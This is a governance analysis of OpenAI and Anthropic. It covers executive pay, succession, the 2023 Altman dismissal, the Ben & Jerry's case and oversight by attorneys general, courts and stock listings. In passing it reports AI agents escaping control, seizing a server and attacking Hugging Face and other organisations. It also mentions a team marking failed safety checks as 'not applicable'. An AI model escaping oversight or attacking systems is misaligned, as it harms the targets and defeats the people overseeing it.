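A safety bonus is unlikely to influence an Anthropic founder whose shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If the share price rises 1%, he gains about $200 million, 40 times a $5 million bonus. As a listed company, Anthropic must disclose what it pays its most senior executives. It must also recover bonuses based on accounts that it later has to correct. That rule does not cover bonuses based on a false safety record, so the board would have to cover them in its own policy.

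By contrast, OpenAI's board would have almost no pay to withhold from Altman, based on the reported figures, and it can't take away his outside investments. OpenAI's tax filing put his 2023 pay at about $76,000. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) notes that in 2024 he denied reports that he would receive a 7% stake in a restructured OpenAI. Outsiders also don't know how OpenAI Group decides its executives' pay, since Not For Private Gain could not confirm that the company has a compensation committee.

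Pay conditions could have more effect one or two levels below the chief executive, on the vice-presidents who decide whether to delay a launch. A board could require them to keep part of their shares for three years after they leave, so that they would bear some of the financial cost of a disaster they had helped to cause.

### Planning for a successor

A chief executive has little reason to fear dismissal if the board has no replacement. Under the UK Code, boards should maintain an effective succession plan for senior management. The New York Stock Exchange requires companies to cover management succession in their governance guidelines, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has no equivalent rule.

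A board needs someone who could take over immediately and two or three people who could be ready within a few years. Directors should meet all of them regularly without the chief executive present, and should know how each behaved when safety and a deadline conflicted. They should also notice if promising candidates keep leaving, because a chief executive who wants to be irreplaceable can push them out.

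A chief executive who is also a founder is harder to replace. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a culture that the founders had built together, his co-founders, including his sister Daniela, the company's president, would be awkward replacements. The directors would need an outsider, or an insider who had disagreed with the founders and stayed.

### What OpenAI's directors believed in 2023

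In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, Brockman (the chair), the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman. In their public statement, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

The examples came later, many of them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026, according to Tabios. *OpenAI board defends CEO Sam Altman against allegations made by former members* (D'Cruze, 2024) reports that Toner had already said on a podcast in 2024 that the board did not know about ChatGPT's launch until it was public, and that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. At the trial she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's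 candour and resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made the allegation that matters most for a board concerned with safety. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). She also accused him of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

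Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). When Musk's lawyer listed other people's accusations, Altman mostly said he wasn't aware of them or asked to see the specific testimony (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Murati and Sutskever both later founded competing companies, which gives them a motive to criticise him. But both also signed the letter demanding his return, so neither has consistently opposed him.

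### How the directors prepared

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He thought they should dismiss Altman. A second memo criticised Brockman. Sutskever sent the memo about Altman by disappearing email and did not send it to Altman, because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He explained this under oath in October 2025, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

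Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo also repeated what she had told Sutskever about why Altman had left an earlier job and why Brockman had left another company. Sutskever had not checked either story with the people involved. Altman had also allegedly misrepresented Jason Kwon's opinion on a safety review to Murati, and Sutskever had not asked Kwon about it. This seems to be the episode that Murati later described in court, so the allegation may well be true. But in 2023 the directors were relying on a second-hand account. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

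One director, Toner, also had a personal dispute with Altman over an article she published in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever said he had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. The dispute made it easier for others to dismiss her concerns about Altman as personal, though it doesn't mean they were wrong.

In the same deposition, Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

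### Five days in November

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, give a dated account of what followed.

| Date | What the board did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Told Altman by video call that he was out; named Murati interim chief executive | Brockman resigned; Microsoft, which had only minutes' notice, publicly promised to continue the partnership |
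| 18 November | Faced demands to reverse the decision | Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return |
| 19 November | Replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch | Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there |
| 20 November | Had not yet given way | About 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned |
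| 22 November | Reinstated Altman as chief executive; every director except D'Angelo agreed to step down | Two new directors agreed to join |

Microsoft made the employees' threat credible. It owned 49% of the for-profit business and could offer staff jobs and computing power. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to find new employers or start a company from nothing.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the purchase was now in doubt. But the letter doesn't show how many signed for financial reasons. Some may have trusted Altman, or feared that colleagues would leave without them. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about losing his equity, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. Reuters reported that it was worth about $5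 billion by November 2025.

The directors made it harder for staff to support them by explaining so little. Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, pressed them for fuller reasons, according to Khaleej Times. At a meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her reading of a nonprofit director's duty is defensible, since a charity may have to close a business that endangers the public. But the board had not told staff of any such danger, and Sutskever himself thought that destroying the company then would "definitely" have been wrong.

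Reuters reported that the remaining directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Staff were unlikely to welcome a plan to put their main competitor in charge.

### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

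In May 2024 the new directors wrote in The Economist that after six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (quoted in D'Cruze). Toner and McCauley maintained that they had acted to protect independent oversight and OpenAI's mission, and pointed out that senior safety staff had left after Altman's return.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Even if no unsafe product led to the dismissal, directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them. The new directors' experience is weak evidence about his earlier conduct, because he had just been reinstated after a dismissal for lack of candour and had good reason to keep them informed. The two directors who oversaw the review had joined under the agreement that brought him back. The review would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published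 the findings in full, with the evidence for each of the old board's main complaints.

### Can mission guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter use the OpenAI case to argue that self-appointed mission guardians, such as OpenAI's nonprofit directors, may do too much as well as too little. Because a goal such as benefiting humanity has no agreed measure, nobody can pay guardians according to how well they pursue it. Investors can't replace them. Guardians may therefore take reckless action that harms both investors and the mission, which they call "double trouble". In their view, OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company, and afterwards Altman stayed while the most safety-minded researchers eventually left.

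When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of 11 on which nine independent directors would choose their own successors and protect the social mission and the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The independent directors had pushed for this against Unilever's wishes.

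At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. In June 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. Two lawsuits between the directors and Unilever followed. Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, which imposed a nine-year limit on the independent directors' terms. The limit removed the chair and two other directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct. Former directors are challenging these changes in court.

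The board responsible for Ben & Jerry's mission could not choose the chief executive who was supposed to carry it out. Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing David Stever, the ice cream maker's chief executive, because he supported the company's activism, according to Fortune (2026).

### Does the argument hold?

Two cases are a weak basis for a general rule, and the harm in each is hard to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results around then. Its chief executive's departure, which Fried and Reiter also mention, followed a failed attempt to buy a large healthcare business and the arrival of an activist investor. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

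Fried and Reiter exclude companies such as Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation's mission fits well with investors' interests. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that foundation-owned companies generally do about as well financially as comparable ordinary ones. The exclusion is reasonable, because foundations like Novo Nordisk's rarely have to choose between mission and profit, but it leaves only the companies where conflict was most likely. Even Ben & Jerry's went two decades without an open conflict. Its directors say they persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008, which suggests that guardians can sometimes protect a mission quietly.

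The directors' motives are also disputed. The claim that OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of their mission rests on the assumption that they acted for safety, but WilmerHale concluded that they acted because they had lost trust in Altman. Fried and Reiter accept that the motives are uncertain and argue that the harm followed either way, which is fair as far as investors are concerned. But if the directors wanted a chief executive who told the board the truth, their decision should be judged by whether later boards were better informed, and the departure of safety researchers doesn't show whether they were.

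Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors. They seem right about Toner's remark, since few such directors would contemplate the company's destruction. But who appointed the directors had little to do with their failures to check the evidence, give Microsoft proper notice and explain themselves to staff. Better preparation could have fixed all three, though employees would still have held shares and Microsoft could still have hired them. The structure made the dismissal risky, and poor preparation made it much more likely to fail, although we can't tell from one case how much each contributed.

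### Do guardians usually give way?

The more common criticism is that guardians do too little. Critics who take this view emphasize how quickly the board surrendered in November 2023. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, and the non-voting board seat it gained after his return, as signs that power had shifted toward commercial interests. They also note that a careful company can lose investors and engineers to less careful rivals, which puts pressure on guardians even when there is no crisis. This fits the earlier argument that employees with large shareholdings can defeat a board that has full legal power to act.

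The case of Ben & Jerry's also supports this view. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) presents it as a warning that an unchecked parent company can endanger a subsidiary's mission. The paper argues that Ben & Jerry's directors were too weak to protect a commitment once it became expensive for Unilever, the parent company.

OpenAI's board failed in both ways within a week, first acting without enough preparation and then giving up. But too little action is probably the greater danger at OpenAI and Anthropic now. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, and they know what happened to the directors who dismissed Altman. At Anthropic, the founders' votes and stockholders' power to end the Trust discourage justified dismissals as well as rash ones. Making guardians easier to remove would reduce the risk of recklessness but make them more timid, a trade-off that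 better preparation avoids.

### Preparing to remove a chief executive

Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) concludes that boards should define authority and escalation clearly. Directors can do most of this while relations with the chief executive are good, and present it as routine planning.

1. Keep a written record throughout the year. It should contain dated, first-hand accounts of serious lapses, along with the chief executive's reply to each. Directors then don't have to choose between a surprise dismissal and a long warning that gives him time to organise resistance. Before a vote, someone outside management should check every allegation the board intends to rely on.
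2. Hire a law firm that does no work for management. It should confirm who can vote, how much notice the meeting needs and what the chief executive's contract promises. At OpenAI, the Foundation and the Group should have separate lawyers.
3. Name a successor who has agreed to serve for at least six months. Before the announcement, she should see the evidence and say whether she would stay if half the senior staff left. Choose a second person in case she changes her mind.
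4. Plan the first day for staff. Directors should speak to everyone within an hour of the announcement and call the 30 or so people whom the company can least afford to lose. They should know beforehand whether any planned share sale would survive and, if possible, have another buyer ready. People who monitor AI systems and guard the company's models must keep working throughout.
5. Find out what investors and suppliers can do. The board should know whether its largest partner could hire the staff, cut off computing power or keep using the technology. It should brief that partner under a confidentiality agreement, early enough for a real conversation but too late for a campaign. A listed American company must also announce a chief executive's departure within four business days.
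6. Write the public explanation before the vote. Two or three specific examples that lawyers have checked will persuade more people than a general phrase about candour. The statement should also answer the question staff will ask first, which at an AI developer is whether the dismissal was about safety.
7. Decide what would make the board reverse its decision, and what it would insist on in return. It might demand an independent inquiry with published findings and a say over who replaces any directors who leave. Directors will negotiate these terms badly if they first think about them after 700 people have threatened to resign.

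## Hold the board itself to account

A board may never use even a good plan, and directors who ignore a problem for years seldom face consequences. Someone outside the board has to be able to find out what the directors did and, if necessary, make them act. OpenAI's directors answer mainly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. Anthropic has no charity above it, so its directors answer mainly to stockholders. Regulators, courts and the public have some power over both companies.

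### What OpenAI must tell the attorneys general

Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet his office twice a year. Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must help set an agenda beforehand and give the office timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission. This part of the memorandum doesn't mention the SSC, which can stop a release, so the office could hold every scheduled meeting without hearing from that committee. The office would do well to ask that Kolter, the SSC's chair, attend.

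The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker voting rights, and before either headquarters moves out of California. The 21 days don't start until the notice includes all material facts. The Delaware Department of Justice also secured advance notice of significant governance changes. But these rules don't cover most of the decisions that shape OpenAI's culture, such as closing a safety team.

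If OpenAI breaks the memorandum, California can sue the company in San Francisco's superior court. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the original restructuring plan, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that written promises give the attorneys general a new and possibly stronger basis for a lawsuit. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide the remedy.

Outsiders have not seen what OpenAI's senior staff and the office discuss. If they met quarterly, they would have met two or three times between the restructuring and the attack on Hugging Face. The Foundation's directors should ask what management said about escaped agents at the last meeting before the attack.

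### Has OpenAI published its first report?

At least once a year, OpenAI Group must publish a "fully public" report that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report should have appeared by about the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and none seems to have come out by early December. The memorandum gives no exact date, and OpenAI could say it needed to finish the year before reporting on it, which would excuse a delay of a few weeks.

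The coalition listed eight topics that the report should cover. There is no report to test, so the next best option is to check what OpenAI has already disclosed on each topic.

| Topic | What is public so far |
|---|---|
| What counts as a safety and security decision | No definition; the contract that gives the SSC its approval right is unpublished |
| When the SSC has used its powers | Kolter's testimony about two formal delays, without dates or models |
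| Staff and money for the SSC | No figures |
| How the SSC learned of incidents | Briefings from July 2026; nothing about the earlier escapes |
| How directors on both boards handle conflicting duties | A training requirement, but no examples |
| How OpenAI would stop competing and assist a safer rival | The promise, which is still in the Charter, but no plan |
| Whether the Foundation's control would survive a stock market listing | No confirmation |
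| Which directors are independent, and by what standard | A general statement that predates the 2026 appointments |

OpenAI has not fully answered any of the eight questions, and the most useful entry comes from a witness in a lawsuit that someone else brought. The company has good reason to keep some of this confidential, such as details of a security incident that attackers could copy. But OpenAI could define "safety and security" without giving away trade secrets, and it could state the SSC's budget in one line.

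A published report could also tell the public little. The memorandum requires it to "demonstrate" progress, which invites a list of achievements, and nobody has to check it. British companies have shown for years how easily a board can write a page on culture that says little. The attorneys general could improve the report by telling OpenAI in advance which questions it should answer.

### How campaigners grade OpenAI

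Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 commitments in September. It rated five as compliant, eight as "presumed compliant" and three as "potentially noncompliant", and left four partly or wholly undecided. It declared no outright breach. The eight presumptions mostly reflect a lack of public evidence either way. OpenAI has since resolved one of the open items by appointing Paul Christiano.

The three doubtful commitments are to consider only the mission on safety issues, to give the Foundation enough resources, and to have a majority of independent directors on the Group's board. On the first, the coalition infers from the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI may not be putting the mission first. This argument is weaker than it looks, because directors can consider only the mission and still make a terrible mistake. To show a breach, someone would need board minutes or a witness to establish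 that directors considered something else, such as revenue.

The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, finding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Both groups opposed the restructuring and want tougher enforcement, so their grades are best read as the case against OpenAI. OpenAI's general defence, in *Built to benefit everyone*, is that its new structure has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. That may well be true, since few rivals have any such governance, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept these 20 promises.

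### California's investigation and lawsuit

California has gone further than any other enforcer. In September 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other security incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

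During the investigation, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but a director who had heard of only 27 would still want to know about the rest.

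The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, an official with quarterly meetings and subpoena power still could not get a full list of incidents. The lawsuit may get more than the subpoenas did, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents and punish it for refusing. The state could then ask for the SSC's minutes and question directors under oath.

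Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. These claims are based on laws that apply to any business, not on breach of the restructuring agreements, so California could bring similar claims against Anthropic.

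The state wants restitution, any profits from the practices, court orders to stop them, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But courts in consumer cases have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a violation, and a million misled customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. An order dictating how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect staff more than either penalty.

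OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has a point, since Anthropic's models breached three organisations. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

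California also has a financial interest in the companies it polices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI firms in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The 2025 memorandum records OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California. Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might hesitate if OpenAI threatened to leave.

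### Federal regulators and other states

The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. The demands, which work much like subpoenas, seek documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards as part of a wider inquiry into whether AI companies are putting consumers at risk. The FTC enforces consumer protection law, so it can act against a company that lies about its safeguards or treats customers unfairly, but it has no general power to make a company pursue its mission.

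Other states are asking questions as well:

- In June, 42 attorneys general began investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection, reports Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.
- In August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter about the Hugging Face attack.
- The same month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena about the attack. It defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and its board members, so the directors' own papers may fall within it.
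- At least eight states have sued over harm they blame on ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press.

With so many investigations, lawyers may come to control what staff write down and what directors read. An engineer who would once have sent a blunt message might phone a colleague instead. Directors can't stop the lawyers from being careful, but they can insist on one complete list of incidents, written in the engineers' own words, and compare it with what the company has told each investigator.

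### Who can sue a public benefit corporation?

Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The statement must contain the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* describes the duty as annual and public, which is what OpenAI promised in the restructuring agreements but more than Delaware requires.

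Stricter duties may achieve little without enforcement. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray checked a sample of benefit corporations in states that required a public report and found that fewer than 10% had produced one. Most such companies are small, and some owners may not have known about the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have plenty of lawyers, so they are much less likely to overlook it, but OpenAI's report was still apparently late.

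Section 367 limits who may sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance the interests they are responsible for. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In March 2026, when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, a 2% stake was worth about $17 billion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives a valuation of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI's November funding round, which makes the same stake worth $25 billion. Only the largest investors could meet the 2% threshold alone. They include Microsoft, which does business with OpenAI, and the Foundation, which could replace the directors more easily than sue them.

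In a listed company, plaintiffs must own either 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Many early employees and any large pension fund would own that many, but Reed Hastings, with 9,410 shares, would not.

The lower threshold makes it easier to bring a case but not to win one. Section 365 still protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must also satisfy the usual rules, such as having owned shares at the time of the events. Stockholders don't have to care about the mission to bring these suits. A hedge fund with $2 million of Anthropic stock could argue that the directors gave too little weight to stockholders when they chose a six-month delay.

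OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues gives a plaintiff a firmer standard. Whitmer thinks holders of 2% of the shares would now have a better chance in a Delaware suit if they argued that the company had ignored safety for profit. The 2% minimum might not even apply, because section 367 covers claims about how directors balance interests and this rule forbids balancing, though that argument seems untested. Shareholders need no minimum holding to claim that directors failed in their duty of oversight, as Boeing's shareholders did.

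Besides suing, OpenAI's investors can remove a Group director by a two-thirds vote, though they can't choose the replacement, according to 80,000 Hours.

### What stockholders can read

Stockholders usually need evidence before they can sue. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. They used to ask for executives' emails as well, and courts sometimes granted those requests.

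In March 2025 Delaware limited most stockholder requests for company records to a list of formal documents. The list includes the certificate and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, papers given to directors, recent financial statements, and the questionnaires in which directors describe their independence. Stockholders must explain their purpose in reasonable detail and ask only for records that relate to it. If the company has no minutes, a court may order it to hand over the nearest equivalent. To get any other record, a stockholder needs a compelling reason and clear and convincing evidence that the record is necessary.

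Supporters of the change wanted to spare companies expensive searches on behalf of lawyers who had only a suspicion. AI developers have an extra reason to welcome it, since their internal messages can reveal how a model works. But the change also denies stockholders most evidence about culture. For example, the evidence that a team marked 40 failed checks as "not applicable" is in the test records and in messages where people joked or worried about the entries. A stockholder could read every board paper from that year and find only that the team had completed its tests.

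The new list does help critics of OpenAI's board in one way. A stockholder with a proper purpose, though not a member of the public, could ask for the independence questionnaires, which would show what directors disclosed about their stakes in OpenAI's suppliers and customers.

### What the public can find out

Charities must make their tax returns public, which is how outsiders noticed the missing word "safely". Financial figures also show what the Foundation does with its wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, and that it gave about $41 million in grants that year. The grants equal roughly 2.5 cents for every $100 of those interests. The comparison is a little unfair, because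 the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months and can't easily sell it. But figures like these are almost no help in judging how well directors oversee the company.

The public learned more about that from *Musk v. Altman*, the suit that a jury rejected in May 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had accused it of betraying its charitable purpose. His suit brought out much of what outsiders know about the SSC, the 2023 dismissal and directors' outside interests. The verdict doesn't establish that OpenAI follows its mission, because a jury decides only the claims in front of it, and Musk did not represent the public. An appeal could change the result, but the testimony will remain public.

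Much of this evidence depended on a lawsuit by a billionaire with a grudge and a rival product. That is uncomfortable because few people could pay for such a case, and a competitor will look for whatever embarrasses the defendant most, which may not be what the public most needs to know.

A few days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for a halt to further AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav. They argue that the companies can't adequately control what they are building. This is a lot to ask of a judge, who would be setting policy for a whole industry by agreeing.

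### What a stock market listing changes

The most obvious effect of a listing is that outsiders learn more. Before its offering, Anthropic had to disclose its accounts, its founders' voting power and the terms of its Trust. It reported revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. The public knows OpenAI's results for the same quarter only because journalists saw documents meant for investors, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

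A listed company must also report every quarter and after certain events. For example, it must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. This rule mainly covers threats to the company's own systems and data. It might have applied to the agents that took control of an OpenAI server in July 2026, but it fits their attack on Hugging Face less well.

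Listed companies also have to be more careful about what they claim. Suppose a developer worth $1.25 trillion tells investors that it monitors every test, then an unmonitored agent causes a disaster and the share price falls 10%. Stockholders lose $125 billion, and those who bought because of the false statement can sue. This gives directors a strong reason to check the company's safety claims before it publishes them, but no reason to promise more. If the company had honestly warned investors that it may skip tests under pressure, such a suit would probably fail.

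A stock market listing also puts pressure on the mission through a share price that changes every day. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months, its employees could see the same day what the delay had cost them. The founders' votes may shield the board from that pressure, but employees would still feel it. Investors, however, can't easily complain about such a delay, because Anthropic warned them in its prospectus.

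OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. It still depends on investors while private. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. It had hoped to raise up to $30 billion but raised $15 billion in November, which would cover about four months of losses at that rate. A board that needs to raise money again by spring may find it harder to delay a launch than the board of a listed company with a small loss would.

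Once OpenAI lists, its owners will include people who never chose to invest in it. According to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*, the ten state attorneys general who complained about Altman's dealings also warned that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers", because they own funds that hold a share of every large company. An investor who can't sell has more reason to complain to the board. Pension funds also own shares across the rest of the economy, so they would lose heavily if OpenAI caused a disaster elsewhere, which brings their interests a little closer to OpenAI's mission.

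Before the listing, the Foundation should publicly confirm that its power to appoint directors and the SSC's approval right will both survive. Investors will want to know what they are buying, and the Foundation's bargaining position will be strongest before the shares go on sale.

### Would other remedies work better?

**Wider standing to sue.** The people a PBC affects can't enforce its purpose. Lawmakers could give that right to recognised nonprofits or to a minimum number of employees. The case against this is that judges know little about AI testing, and that opponents and competitors would use lawsuits to slow a company down. Fear of being sued can also make directors write less down and ask fewer awkward questions. A narrow version would avoid most of these problems. Outsiders could ask a court to make a company publish a report it owes, but not to award damages or overrule a release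 decision. The judge would only need to check whether the report exists, which takes no knowledge of AI.

**Measurable mission targets.** A board could commit to measurable targets, such as how fast staff fix serious faults for users who don't pay, and report on them every year. Stockholders and attorneys general could then check the results against the targets. But these targets could be as easy or as misleading as those in executives' bonus plans, and no set of figures could capture whether AI benefits all of humanity. Targets would be safer as a minimum than as a definition of success, with an outside auditor to check them and no bonus attached.

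**A separate nonprofit board.** If no Foundation director sat on the Group's board, the people who judge the Group would not be judging their own decisions. But OpenAI objects that this would fragment governance, and a separate board might also start disputes, as happened at Ben & Jerry's. The Foundation would still have a financial interest, since its grants would depend on the share price. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* went further, urging the attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business. A charity with no stake could judge the company more freely, but it would have no more control than any other critic unless it kept its special voting rights.

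Of these, a mostly separate board would probably help OpenAI the most. It wouldn't need a new law or a sympathetic judge, and it would help before a disaster as well as after one. If four of the nine shared directors gave up their seats at the Group, a majority of the Foundation's board could review the Group's decisions without having made them, and the five directors still on both boards could keep the others informed.
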